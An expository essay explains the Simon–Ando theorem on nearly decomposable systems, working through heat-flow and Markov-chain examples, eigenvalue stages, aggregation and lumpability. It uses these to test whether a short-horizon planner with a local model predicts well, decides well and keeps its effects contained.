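# The Simon–Ando theorem and the case for confining planners to short horizons

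## Nearly decomposable systems and the question about planners

The Simon–Ando theorem applies to large systems whose parts fall into groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Over a short period, each group behaves almost as if the others did not exist. The groups do affect one another over a long period, but only as wholes, so one number per group is enough to follow the entire system. Herbert Simon and Albert Ando published the theorem in 1961, and economists, engineers and computer scientists have since used it to study large systems one part at a time.

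The theorem also suggests an argument about planning. If events elsewhere take days to affect a group, then a planner who looks only a few hours ahead seems to need a model of that group alone, and seems unlikely to disturb anything outside it. Whether this follows depends on exactly what the theorem covers, which is easiest to explain with Simon and Ando's own example.

### The insulated building

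*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) reuses the example from the 1961 paper. A building's outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and poorly insulating partitions divide each room into several cubicles, each with a thermometer. At the start, temperatures vary widely between cubicles and between rooms. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a great deal. Several days later, the differences between rooms have almost disappeared too. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperatures continue to change.

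The equations of heat flow turn the building into a square table of numbers, a matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which heat passes from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of difference between them. It is zero where the two cubicles share no wall, large where only a partition divides them, and small where a room wall does. Simon drew a case with eight cubicles in three rooms. When the cubicles of each room stand next to one another in the list, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal:

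| | Room A (3 cubicles) | Room B (2 cubicles) | Room C (3 cubicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Room A** | large | at most ε | at most ε |
| **Room B** | at most ε | large | at most ε |
| **Room C** | at most ε | at most ε | large |

No entry outside the squares exceeds a small number, ε (epsilon). A system with a matrix of this form is *nearly decomposable*. A *block* is a group of variables that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest, here the cubicles of one room. The *coupling*, ε, is the strength of the links between blocks. If every entry outside the squares were zero, the system would be *completely* decomposable, and the building would behave like three separate buildings. Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, write the nearly decomposable case as P = P\* + εC, where P is the matrix of the actual system, P\* is the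 same matrix with zeros outside the blocks, and C holds the pattern of the weak links. Anyone who studies one room by itself uses P\* and assumes it is close enough to P.

### States, Markov chains and eigenvalues

Much of the later work on the theorem concerns probabilities rather than heat, but the mathematics is the same. For example, suppose a night watchman is always in one of two cubicles. The cubicle he is in is the *state*. Every hour he stays put with probability 0.7 and crosses to the other with probability 0.3. A *transition matrix* is a table of such probabilities, with one row for each state he might be in. A *Markov chain* is a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. If the watchman starts in the first cubicle, the probability of finding him there is 0.7 after one hour, 0.58 after two and about 0.53 after three, and it continues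 to approach one half.

The same four numbers can describe temperatures. If each cubicle's temperature after an hour is 0.7 times its current temperature plus 0.3 times its neighbour's, a gap of 10 degrees between them shrinks to 4 degrees after one hour, 1.6 after two and 0.64 after three. The multiplier 0.4 is an *eigenvalue* of the matrix, the factor by which one pattern of deviation shrinks or grows at each step. Here the pattern is "one cubicle warmer than the other". The other eigenvalue, exactly 1, belongs to the pattern "both cubicles equally warm", which never fades because no heat leaves the pair.

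If two whole rooms of equal size each move towards the other's temperature by 1 percent of the difference every hour, the temperature gap between them has an eigenvalue of 0.98. A gap of 10 degrees is still about 6 degrees after a day and about a third of a degree after a week. An eigenvalue near 1 always means slow decay. The difference between hours and days in Simon's story corresponds to the difference between eigenvalues of 0.4 and 0.98.

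For a Markov chain, the coupling is the largest probability of leaving a block in one step. A watchman who leaves his room with probability 0.01 an hour stays for 100 hours on average, and long before he leaves, the cubicle he started in stops affecting where in the room he is likely to be. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, describe a particularly vivid case of the theorem, in which groups of states mix fast inside and a random walker seldom escapes them. They add that escape must be slower than the mixing inside every group, so one group that mixes too slowly is enough to spoil the separation of time scales for the whole chain.

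### Where the theorem came from

The theorem was originally meant to defend a practice in economics. In a partial-equilibrium study, an economist analyses one market, say wheat, and treats prices and incomes everywhere else as fixed, even though every market affects others through costs and wages. Earlier studies had dealt with systems that split into fully independent parts. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems whose parts are nearly independent. They showed that such a system can be represented as a set of independent subsystems and a small system with one variable for each subsystem. They argued that economists can ignore weak links because this representation separates the short run from the long run.

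Franklin Fisher, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ando then took the result to political scientists. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, pointed out how much of social science relies on the same simplification. Economists study one country while paying little attention to the rest of the world, and whole disciplines take as given the variables that neighbouring disciplines study. If the neglected influences matter, the results may have little bearing on real problems. The theorems guarantee that any standard of accuracy short of perfection can be met if the links are weak enough, even if they are not zero, though a stricter standard requires weaker links. They do not establish whether the links in a given economy or arms race (one of Fisher and Ando's own examples) are in fact that weak. Fisher and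 Ando also noted that the theorems were strictly known only for linear relations, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect, though Fisher had just extended the main results to one class of nonlinear systems. Research on the nonlinear case has continued. *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (2015) offers quantitative tools for it, intended partly for biology and neuroscience, where the gap between fast and slow processes can be quite small.

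Most readers know the idea from Simon's 1962 essay, where he states it in two propositions without mathematics. In the short run, each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each subsystem's behaviour depends on the others only in an aggregate way. For example, a room's temperature depends on the average temperature next door, not on which cubicle there is warm.

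Simon admitted that near decomposability is a strong property and that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have it, but he found it far from rare in nature. Typical covalent bonds, which hold atoms together in a molecule, have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10, so if ε is set just below the strength of a covalent bond, the blocks are the molecules. In a firm, he thought, the boundaries between departments separate the blocks. He generalised this into an "empty world hypothesis", according to which most things have only weak connections with most other things. The economy fitted this hypothesis with one exception, consumption, which has strong links to most of the other sectors.

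Simon also doubted his own evidence, because we may largely fail to understand complex systems that lack a hierarchy of parts, and so hierarchical systems may seem common partly because they are the ones we notice. Yu and colleagues are more sceptical about large, varied networks. The theorem requires every element to belong to exactly one group and all the groups to share the same division between fast and slow, and they see little reason for that uniformity to arise by itself.

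### From executives to planners

Simon's essay connects the theorem's subject with planning in one remark. He thought it probably true of social systems, as of physical ones, that subsystems have the faster dynamics and the larger systems they make up have the slower. As support, he mentioned a general belief that executives plan further ahead the higher they stand in the organisation. He added that dealings between executives probably last longer and come at longer intervals near the top. This evidence is thin, and Simon did not present it as more than that. It also describes only how organisations seem to work, so a rule about who should plan what would need a further argument.

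A *planner* is anything that chooses its actions by predicting their results and comparing them, such as a person, a department, or a program that runs a heating system. Its *planning horizon*, H, is the number of future steps whose results count in the choice. If a heating program works in hourly steps, with H = 1 it compares only the temperatures predicted for one hour from now, and with H = 72 it compares those predicted over the next three days. A *local model* is a model of one block that sets the links to all other blocks to zero. A local model of a room in Simon's building treats the room's walls as perfect insulators.

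The case for confinement combines three claims, each of which can fail while the others hold. The rooms exchange heat over days and the planner plans only an hour ahead, so, the argument goes, we may as well give it just one room's thermometers, that room's heater and a local model. This would save a good deal of measuring and computing.

The *prediction claim* is that a local model predicts its block well within the *short-run window*, the period in which ignoring the links between blocks keeps the error within a stated limit. In the two-room example above, 1 percent of the temperature difference passes between the rooms each hour. Suppose both rooms are at 18 degrees and the planner's heater brings room A up to 20. An hour later, the local model still predicts 20 degrees for room A, while the true figure is 19.98, a difference too small for most thermostats to register. The length of the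 window depends on how much error is acceptable. It lasts about 34 hours if the limit is half a degree, and about five hours if it is a tenth.

The *decision claim* is that a plan made with the local model is nearly as good, over the planner's own horizon, as one made with the full model. Accurate predictions are not enough to establish this. Suppose room B is at 26 degrees and a door connects it to room A. A planner with the full model would open the door and warm room A without burning fuel. A planner with the local model burns fuel because its model contains no room B, even though its forecasts of the heater's effects are right to within a tenth of a degree. Conversely, if room A is at 12 degrees and the only choice is whether to turn the heater on or off, a forecast that is wrong by a whole degree leads to the same decision as a perfect one. Whether the decision claim holds depends on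 which actions the planner has and how much their results differ.

The *containment claim* is that the effects of a short-horizon planner's actions on other blocks stay small. The planner's success at its own task is not evidence for this claim. In the example of the two rooms at 18 degrees, suppose the planner runs its heater for up to an hour each morning to bring room A to 20. The local model is wrong by at most 0.02 degrees over that hour, and no better plan for the hour exists. But part of the heat passes through the wall overnight, so room A is a little too cool each morning and the planner heats it again. Room B, which nobody intended to heat, reaches about 18.4 degrees after one day, 19.5 after a week and 19.9 after two weeks. By then, almost half of all the heat the planner has produced is in room B.

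Repetition makes the effect larger, but a single use of the heater is enough to produce it. If the planner had used the heater on the first morning only, both rooms would have settled at 19 degrees, with half of that hour's heat on the far side of the wall. This is consistent with the theorem, and Simon's proposition about the long run would lead us to expect it, because one block acts on another through aggregates such as the temperature of room A as a whole. Both of his propositions describe a system running by itself, with no one inside it choosing what to do. The prediction claim stays close to that setting, but the decision and containment claims depart from it, and each needs premises about the planner that the theorem does not supply.

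## What the theorem says about the short run, and why it holds

Ando and Simon studied systems whose next state is a fixed linear function of the present one. If x(t) is the list of all the variables at step t, the system obeys

x(t+1) = A x(t), with A = A\* + εC.

As in the building example, A\* is the matrix without the links between blocks, and εC adds them back. After t steps, x(t) = Aᵗ x(0), so the powers of A determine how the system evolves from its starting state. A local model uses A\* instead, so for a system that runs by itself, the prediction claim depends on how long Aᵗ and A\*ᵗ stay close.

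### A chain with four states

Suppose the night watchman now looks after four cubicles: a1 and a2 in room a, and b1 and b2 in room b. One-way doors lead from a2 to b1 and from b2 back to a1, and he seldom uses either. Each row of the table gives the probabilities for his next step from one cubicle.

| From | to a1 | to a2 | to b1 | to b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| **a2** | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0 |
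| **b1** | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **b2** | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The coupling is ε = 0.02. The rows of A correspond to the states the system moves from, so the probabilities x(t) form a row vector and x(t+1) = x(t)A. This choice of notation doesn't affect the eigenvalues.

The simplest way to produce A\* is to delete the two links and add the 0.02 probability of each to the watchman's probability of staying put. Without this adjustment, the rows for a2 and b2 would add up to only 0.98. The probability of staying rises to 0.40 in a2 and 0.50 in b2. Each room is then a separate two-state chain. The probabilities settle at 0.75 for a1 and 0.25 for a2 in room a, and at one half for each cubicle in room b.

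### From eigenvalues to the short run

The proof begins with the eigenvalues of A. They solve a polynomial equation whose coefficients come from the entries of the matrix, and a small change in the coefficients moves the solutions only a little. For the watchman's chain the equation is

[λ² − (1.2 − ε)λ + 0.2 − 0.8ε] × [λ² − (1 − ε)λ − 0.5ε] = 0.1ε².

Each bracket belongs to one room. The right-hand side comes from the only circuit through both rooms, a1 to a2 to b1 to b2 and back to a1. With ε = 0, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2 for room a, and 1 and 0 for room b. With ε = 0.02, they are 1, 0.985, 0.185 and −0.010, so none has moved by more than 0.015. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues give the general version in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, which applies the theorem to evolution. For any small distance δ, a small enough ε keeps every eigenvalue of A within δ of its counterpart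 in A\*.

The eigenvalues therefore fall into two groups. If the doors were locked, each room would have one eigenvalue of exactly 1, because the watchman could never leave it. The weak links between the rooms keep these eigenvalues close to 1. One stays at exactly 1, because he is always somewhere in the building. The other, 0.985, belongs to a slow mode, the difference between the rooms. The remaining eigenvalues, 0.185 and −0.010, belong to differences between cubicles in the same room and would be much the same with the doors locked.

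The next step takes the powers of A apart. When all the eigenvalues differ, Aᵗ is a sum with one term for each,

Aᵗ = λ₁ᵗ Z₁ + λ₂ᵗ Z₂ + … + λₙᵗ Zₙ.

Each Zᵢ is a fixed matrix, the product of the column eigenvector and the row eigenvector that belong to λᵢ. Its entries measure how much the pattern associated with λᵢ contributes to one state's influence on another. Only the multipliers λᵢᵗ change with time, so after three steps a term with an eigenvalue of 0.185 is almost gone, while a term with 0.985 has hardly changed.

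For a watchman who starts in a1, the expansion gives the probability of finding him in a1 after t steps as

0.505 + 0.254 × 0.985ᵗ + 0.240 × 0.185ᵗ,

apart from a term that never exceeds 0.0004. The local model of room a gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2ᵗ. The formulas look rather different, but for the first few steps 0.985ᵗ is close to 1, so the first two terms of the true formula add up to about 0.76 and behave like a constant. The probability of finding him in b1 is 0.169 − 0.170 × 0.985ᵗ, plus fast terms that are each smaller than 0.01. Here the two large terms nearly cancel at the start, and the watchman appears in room b only as 0.985ᵗ falls away from 1.

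Two theorems in the 1961 paper generalize this argument, and Shpak and colleagues restate both. Theorem 4.1 concerns the fast terms. For any ξ greater than zero, if the coupling is weak enough, every entry of a fast term's Z matrix is within ξ of the matching entry for A\*. Since A\* has no links between blocks, its fast patterns lie wholly inside their own blocks, so with weak enough coupling those of A lie almost wholly inside them too. In the watchman's chain, the largest difference between matching entries is about 0.05.

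The theorem leaves out the leading term of each block because the slow terms of A need not individually resemble those of the separate rooms. Both isolated rooms have the eigenvalue 1, so any mixture of "he is in room a" and "he is in room b" lasts forever under A\*. Once the rooms are linked, however weakly, only one mixture lasts and another fades slowly.

However, the slow Z matrices add up to nearly the same matrix for A and A\* if the fast ones are nearly the same for both. This is because every multiplier equals 1 at t = 0, and all the Z matrices together add up to the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) for both A and A\*. In the watchman's chain, the two slow sums agree to within 0.012 in all sixteen entries. Almost all of the later difference between Aᵗ and A\*ᵗ comes from the slow multipliers falling below 1, and the smaller ε is, the longer that takes.

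### Four stages

Theorem 4.2 splits the formula for one variable into five parts: the term with the largest eigenvalue of the whole system, the leading term of the variable's own block, the leading terms of the other blocks, the fast terms of its own block, and the fast terms of the other blocks. For chosen limits on the ratios between these parts, there are four times with the following properties.

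| Time | What it marks |
|---|---|
| T₀ | After it, the block's own fast terms are small beside its own leading term |
| T₁ | Until it, everything due to links between blocks is small beside what the block would do alone |
| T₂ | After it, all fast terms are small beside all leading terms |
| T₃ | After it, everything else is small beside the term with the largest eigenvalue |

Iwasaki and Bhandari call the resulting stages short-run dynamics (movement inside the blocks), short-run equilibrium (a local equilibrium in each block), long-run dynamics (movement between blocks) and long-run equilibrium (equilibrium of the whole system). A watchman who starts in a1 goes through these stages as follows.

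| Step | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | Room a in total | a1 in the local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.242 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.991 | 0.752 |
| 10 | 0.724 | 0.235 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.959 | 0.750 |
| 46 | 0.632 | 0.205 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.837 | 0.750 |
| 300 | 0.508 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.161 | 0.671 | 0.750 |
| limit | 0.505 | 0.163 | 0.169 | 0.163 | 0.668 | 0.750 |

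By step 3 it hardly matters which cubicle of room a he started in. Given that he is still in room a, the chance that he is in a1 is 0.756 if he started in a1 and 0.750 if he started in a2. Which room he started in matters for far longer. Half of the initial difference between starting in room a and in room b remains after about 46 steps, and 1 percent after about 307. During this time a1 remains roughly 3.1 times as likely as a2, while the chance that he is in room a falls from nearly 1 to about two thirds.

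Meyer and Wessell (2010) give formulas for the two middle stages in *Stochastic Data Clustering*. During what they call short-term stabilization, x(t) is approximately (α₁c₁, α₂c₂, …, αₖcₖ), where cᵢ is the list of equilibrium probabilities inside block i and αᵢ is a constant weight that depends on the starting point. During middle-run evolution, the lists stay the same but the weights change with time. For the watchman, c₁ is the ratio between a1 and a2, and the weights are the probabilities of the two rooms.

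The local model predicts a ratio of exactly 3 to 1, but the true ratio is 3.1 to 1. They differ because he always leaves room a from a2 and returns to a1. Meyer and Wessell avoid this error by using the *stochastic complement* of a block, which reassigns the probability of leaving the block to the states where the chain eventually re-enters. For room a, this adds the 0.02 probability of leaving from a2 to the probability of moving from a2 to a1. The row for a2 becomes 0.62 and 0.38, and the two-state chain settles at exactly 3.1 to 1. Working out where he re-enters requires knowing the other room, so a planner with a purely local model cannot make this correction.

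Meyer and Wessell also write that short-run behaviour completely determines the long-run equilibrium, but they claim less in their fuller account, and the watchman's chain shows why they have to. Watching him for a few steps in each room reveals how he divides his time within that room, but the split between the rooms, two thirds to one third, depends on the weak links. If the probability of going from a2 to b1 were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the first three steps would look almost the same, but in the long run he would spend about four fifths of his time in room a.

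Restatements of the theorem differ on when the last stage begins. In Shpak and colleagues' inequalities it begins after T₃, but in their commentary the whole system is already approaching its global equilibrium from T₂ onwards. The inequalities must be right, because in the watchman's chain the fast terms are negligible by step 3, which is all T₂ requires, yet the rooms take hundreds of steps to reach equilibrium. The order is therefore T₀, T₁, T₂, T₃, and movement between blocks lasts from T₁ until T₃. The position of T₂ matters least, because fast terms that are negligible at T₀ generally remain so.

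All the blocks of a Markov chain have leading eigenvalues near 1, but in other systems one block may fade much sooner than another. Iwasaki and Bhandari's worked example has four species in two pairs. It uses continuous time, so an eigenvalue is a rate, and −0.565 means that a quantity shrinks to about 57 percent of its size in one unit of time. The leading rates of the two pairs are −0.565 and −2.617, the fast rates are close to −50 and −47, and the links between pairs are only 0.001 to 0.003. If both pairs start with equal totals, the equations imply that after about 3.5 units of time the second pair's own activity has fallen below the small amount that reaches it from the first. The unchanged links matter by then because T₁ depends on the ratio between the activity they bring in and the pair's own, which is now very small.

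For the same reason, the theorem gives a weaker guarantee about a block that starts out empty. While the watchman is in room a, his probability of being in room b is zero in the local model. The true figure at step 3 is 0.009, so the absolute error is small, but scaling the local model's figure cannot correct it because any multiple of zero is still zero. A "small" effect from links between blocks can mean one that is small in absolute size or small relative to what was there before, and the two can differ widely.

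### The accuracy comes before the coupling

The short-run guarantee holds when the coupling is weak enough for a chosen accuracy and number of steps. For every error η > 0 and every number of steps T, there is an ε₀ > 0 such that, if ε < ε₀, the local model is wrong by at most η at every step up to T. The threshold ε₀ depends on η, T, A\* and C, but the theorem does not give its value. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, later worked out how the error depends on the coupling and on properties of the blocks.

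Suppose the local model's probabilities must stay within 0.01 of the true ones for the first ten steps. The watchman's chain fails at the first step, because he goes from a2 to b1 with probability 0.02 and the local model gives that move a probability of zero. If both links had a probability of 0.002, the chain would pass. For the same accuracy over 100 steps, the link probabilities would have to be lower, and 0.0002 would be low enough.

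For a fixed number of steps, this guarantee is little more than continuity. Every entry of Aᵗ is a polynomial in ε, so it approaches the matching entry of A\*ᵗ as ε shrinks, whatever the blocks' internal structure. The eigenvalues are needed for periods that grow longer as the links weaken, and they show why the proportions inside each block survive after the local model has become inaccurate. They also show that T₀, the time a block needs to settle, depends almost entirely on the block itself, while T₁ depends on the links and can be made arbitrarily late by weakening them.

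For a given coupling, T₁ may come too early for a local equilibrium to appear. If the limit for both time scales is 1 percent, the watchman's chain has no second stage, because the fast multiplier doesn't fall below 0.01 until step 3, and the slow multiplier, 0.985, is already more than 1 percent below 1 after a single step. If the slow multiplier may lose up to 10 percent, the stage lasts from step 3 to step 7. Under the 1 percent limit, the stage would last from step 3 to step 6 with links of 0.002, and until about step 67 with links of 0.0002.

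Ando and Simon described systems whose entries outside the blocks "approach zero in the limit", so their theorem concerns a family of matrices with ever weaker links between blocks. A real building or firm is one member of such a family, with one value of ε. Anyone who wants to give a planner a local model of it needs to know how many steps are safe at that value. The 1961 theorem doesn't give that number, and it supports the prediction claim only in the sense that the claim would be true if the links were weak enough.

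### What the proof assumes

*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel 1996) gives a qualitative proof for Markov chains, whose matrices are stochastic, meaning that each row consists of probabilities that add up to 1. The typical case has two blocks, and the entries inside each block are all larger than the entries that lead out of it. The watchman's chain easily meets this condition, since the smallest entry inside either room is 0.20. As the matrix is raised to higher powers, the rows within each block first become nearly identical, so the starting state inside the block stops mattering. In the third power of the watchman's matrix, the block for room a already has the nearly identical rows (0.750, 0.242) and (0.725, 0.242). Later, blocks in the same column become multiples of one another, and eventually the starting block stops mattering too.

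Weak links alone do not ensure this sequence, since one slowly mixing block can disrupt it. Iwasaki and Bhandari, following Courtois, use eigenvalues to state the condition that the leading term of every block must outlast every fast term in the whole system. The watchman's chain easily meets this condition, with a leading eigenvalue of 0.985 against a fast one of 0.185.

The theorem also takes the division into blocks as given. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of a poor division, using a standard model of a power network made of three copies of a smaller network joined by a few lines. They merged one copy into a single variable, and the rest of the simulated network behaved much as before. When they merged an arbitrary part instead, the results differed badly from the full simulation.

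Yu and colleagues' own method looks for one block at a time, without dividing the whole system. For a group of states and a period t, it averages two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that a random walker has not yet left the group and one for how far the walker's position has settled inside it. In the power network, the three copies scored 0.753, 0.753 and 0.807, and the two parts of an arbitrary division scored 0.611 and 0.646. They also proved a local version of the theorem. If a group scores high on both counts at some time, its effect on the rest of the system is negligible before then, and a single variable can represent it afterwards. This result falls short of the containment claim because it covers the response to one impulse, meaning one arrival of probability in the group, while a planner that acts at every step supplies a long series of impulses.

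Meyer and Wessell use the theorem in reverse, finding the blocks from the stages. They adjust a matrix of similarities so that each row and column sums to 1, run it as a Markov chain, and look for groups of states whose probabilities have become nearly equal. This works when probabilities even out within each group before they even out across the whole system, so it relies on the separation of time scales that the theorem describes.

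Linearity is a more serious restriction, although a change of variables sometimes removes the difficulty. In the evolutionary models of Shpak and colleagues, the frequency of a genotype depends on the average fitness of the population, which makes the equations nonlinear. Counting organisms instead of frequencies makes them linear, but only for haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene. In diploid organisms, which carry two, inheritance adds quadratic terms. Many fitness landscapes met the theorem's conditions when mutation was rare enough, though some did so only trivially, and the conditions were hard to meet once organisms recombined their genes.

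The nonlinear extension helps less with short-run planning than it might seem to. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, studied prices in an economy where doubling all inputs doubles output. The results similar to those for linear systems concern where prices tend in the long run, whereas the prediction claim is about the first few steps.

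### Influence in one direction

In many systems, one part strongly affects another but is only weakly affected by it. A large country's economy, for example, may affect a small neighbour's far more than the neighbour's affects it. Ando and Fisher extended the theorem to such systems. They call a system with weak links in both directions "nearly *completely* decomposable", and they use "nearly decomposable" to also cover systems in which the influence in one direction is strong.

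Their example is a series of arms races, numbered so that a country's armaments may depend strongly on those in lower-numbered races but only weakly on those in higher-numbered ones. The proof then compares A with a block-triangular matrix, which has zeros on only one side of its diagonal blocks. The eigenvalues of this matrix are those of its diagonal blocks, so the first step of the proof carries over, and the conclusions are substantially the same. But while an analyst can still study the first arms race alone, the later ones now require the earlier ones as inputs.

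Fisher and Ando's other example, about political parties, shows how a model of one block can include a strong outflow. Suppose minor parties lose many voters to major ones and win few back. The minor parties' strength relative to one another then depends mainly on how voters move among them, so an analyst can study them as a separate group. Fisher and Ando point out that a model of this group still accounts for some minor parties losing more voters to the major ones than others do. The model includes the rate at which each party keeps its voters, and greater losses to the major parties lower that rate, other things being equal.

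One change to the watchman's chain illustrates this. He now goes from a2 to b1 with probability 0.30 and stays in a2 with probability 0.10, while the probability of returning from b2 to room a remains 0.02. A model of room a that includes the 30 percent chance of leaving predicts room a well, because he rarely comes back. But most of what happens in room b during the first dozen or so steps depends on arrivals from room a. The theorem covers this case, in which the prediction claim holds for a planner in room a but the containment claim fails.

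### Fixed coefficients and no one in control

In the equation x(t+1) = A x(t), the matrix A is the same at every step and nothing enters from outside. A planner can break these conditions by changing A or by adding an outside input, and the two have different consequences.

If something adds to the system at each step, as a heater adds heat, the equation becomes x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t), where u(t) is the addition. The eigenvalues stay the same, but each addition builds on what remains of the earlier ones. If the four states are cubicles and the table gives the weights for averaging their temperatures, a constant push on the difference between the rooms builds up to about 67 times its one-step size, because 1/(1 − 0.985) is about 67. A constant push on the difference inside room a builds up to only 1.2 times its one-step size. A small, steady push can therefore cause a large change in a pattern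 that changes very slowly on its own.

The planner may also change the matrix itself. If someone props open the door from a2, so that the watchman goes through it with probability 0.38 instead of 0.02, the eigenvalues and the blocks both change, and calculations for the old matrix no longer apply. A planner with several actions has a matrix for each of them. For the theorem to cover it, every matrix would have to be nearly decomposable with the same blocks, and the planner would have to keep to one action, because the proof takes powers of a single matrix and switching actions produces a product of different ones.

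## How each block becomes one variable in the long run

Once the proportions inside each room have settled, only the two rooms' totals still change noticeably. The second half of the theorem covers this later period, when a small system with one variable per block is enough to track the full one.

### The aggregate matrix

To build the small system, we need the probability of going from one block to another in a single step. At first this depends on where in the block the watchman is. If xᵢ is the probability of state i, the chance that he moves from block I to block J, given that he is in I, is the sum of xᵢAᵢⱼ over every i in I and j in J, divided by the total probability of I. Once the block has settled, each xᵢ divided by that total is close to vᵢ, the equilibrium probability of state i in the local model. Putting vᵢ in its place gives one fixed number for each pair of blocks, which Shpak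 and colleagues derive in much the same way:

Â(I, J) = Σ vᵢ Aᵢⱼ, summed over i in I and j in J.

The flow from one block to another is therefore the sum of the leaks from its states, each weighted by that state's share of the settled block. In room a, only a2 leaks, with probability 0.02, and it holds a quarter of the room's probability, so the room leaks 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 per step. In room b, b2 also leaks with probability 0.02 but holds half of the room's probability, so the room leaks 0.01 per step.

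| From | to room a | to room b |
|---|---|---|
| **Room a** | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| **Room b** | 0.010 | 0.990 |

This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 1 − 0.005 − 0.01 = 0.985, and the slow eigenvalue of the full chain is 0.9851. In equilibrium the flows in the two directions are equal, so the matrix predicts that room a holds twice as much probability as room b, or two thirds of the total. The exact long-run share is 0.668.

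The small error comes from the way he enters each room. The aggregate matrix gives average visits of 1/0.005 = 200 steps to room a and 100 steps to room b. But he always arrives in the cubicle without an exit and has to reach the other one first, so the visits actually average 205 and 102 steps, and he spends 205/307 = 0.668 of his time in room a.

The weights matter much more than this error suggests. Shpak and colleagues compare the formula that uses the settled weights with a least-squares formula meant to fit all times equally well. If the aggregates are plain totals, the least-squares formula gives every state in a block the same weight. For the watchman, it puts the leak at 0.01 in both directions, so it predicts that he divides his time evenly between the rooms. In some of their evolutionary models, the settled weights gave good results and the least-squares formula gave misleading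 ones. In others the reverse was true, presumably because the fast and slow processes in those models were poorly separated.

### Exact lumpability

The aggregate matrix is exact if the Markov chain is *lumpable* with respect to the division into blocks, meaning that all the states in a block have the same total probability of moving to any given other block. Suppose the watchman's chance of leaving the room at each step were 0.005 from either cubicle of room a and 0.01 from either cubicle of room b. The table above would then give the exact probability that he is in each room from the first step onwards, wherever he started, because his chance of leaving a room would not depend on which cubicle he was in.

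Lumpability doesn't require weak links. Leaks of 0.4 and 0.3 would also allow it, although a local model of either room would then be useless after one step. Weak links also don't guarantee lumpability. The watchman's own chain isn't lumpable, because a1 leaks nothing and a2 leaks 0.02. His starting cubicle therefore has a small effect that lasts as long as the slow mode. After 46 steps he is in room a with probability 0.837 if he started in a1 and 0.825 if he started in a2. The aggregate matrix gives 0.833 in both cases.

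When all the links between blocks are weak, the leaks from different states in a block can't differ by much in absolute terms. This approximate version of the property is called *quasi-lumpability*. *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* shows that nearly decomposable chains have it, with the same blocks, and uses it to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of each block. The calculation only involves systems of equations with one unknown per block. But knowing only the range of the leaks may tell us very little about the long run. For the watchman, the leak from either room lies between 0 and 0.02, depending on the cubicle, which allows any long-run share for room a from 0 to 1. We need the settled proportions to narrow that share down.

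### Separable at first, aggregable later

A system is *separable* during a period if a local model of each block describes it well enough, and *aggregable* if the block totals can be followed without any detail from inside the blocks. Shpak and colleagues point out that a nearly decomposable system has these properties at different times.

| Period | Separable? | Aggregable? |
|---|---|---|
| Before T₀ | Yes | Not yet |
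| From T₀ to T₁ | Yes | Yes |
| After T₁ | No longer | Yes |

(In their summary the last period begins at T₂, but the guarantee for the local model already ends at T₁.)

Before T₀, the probabilities of the watchman's positions inside his room are still shifting, and the aggregate matrix can be wrong about the next step. If he starts in a2, his chance of leaving room a on the next step is 0.02, four times the figure in the table. After T₁, the proportions inside the room have settled, but the local model keeps the room's total probability at 1 while the true total falls. Between T₀ and T₁ either model will do, but little changes in that period, since the proportions have already settled and the totals have hardly begun to move.

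The middle period can also be missing, as it is for the watchman when the limit is 1 percent. At steps 1 and 2 neither simplification meets that limit, so the full four-state matrix is needed. Shpak and colleagues contrast this with exactly aggregable systems, in which the block totals are sufficient at every time. They also call these systems decomposable at all times, but they mean only that no variable belongs to two blocks. The blocks may still influence one another strongly.

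### Making the separation exact

In 1989 the mathematician Carl Meyer replaced the approximate local proportions with exact ones. His tool was the stochastic complement, the corrected version of a block in which the probability of leaving goes to the states where the chain re-enters. For room a it is

S = A_aa + A_ab (I − A_bb)⁻¹ A_ba,

where A_ab is the part of the matrix that leads from room a to room b, and the other parts are named in the same way. The inverse equals I + A_bb + A_bb² + …, so it adds up excursions of every length: out of room a, any number of steps inside room b, and back. Tifenbach (2011), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, compares this to fast-forwarding a recording whenever the chain is outside the block. For room a, the formula gives the corrected row for a2 from earlier, 0.62 and 0.38.

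The complement of room a settles at 0.756 for a1 and 0.244 for a2, and that of room b at 0.510 for b1 and 0.490 for b2. With these weights, the aggregate formula gives leaks of 0.00488 and 0.00980 and a share for room a of 0.668, which is exactly the true value. Meerbach, Fischer and Schütte (2003), in *Eigenvalue Bounds on Restrictions of Reversible Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, restate Meyer's general result that the equilibrium proportions of the complements, together with a small matrix with one row per block, determine the whole chain's long-run distribution exactly, however strong the links between blocks are.

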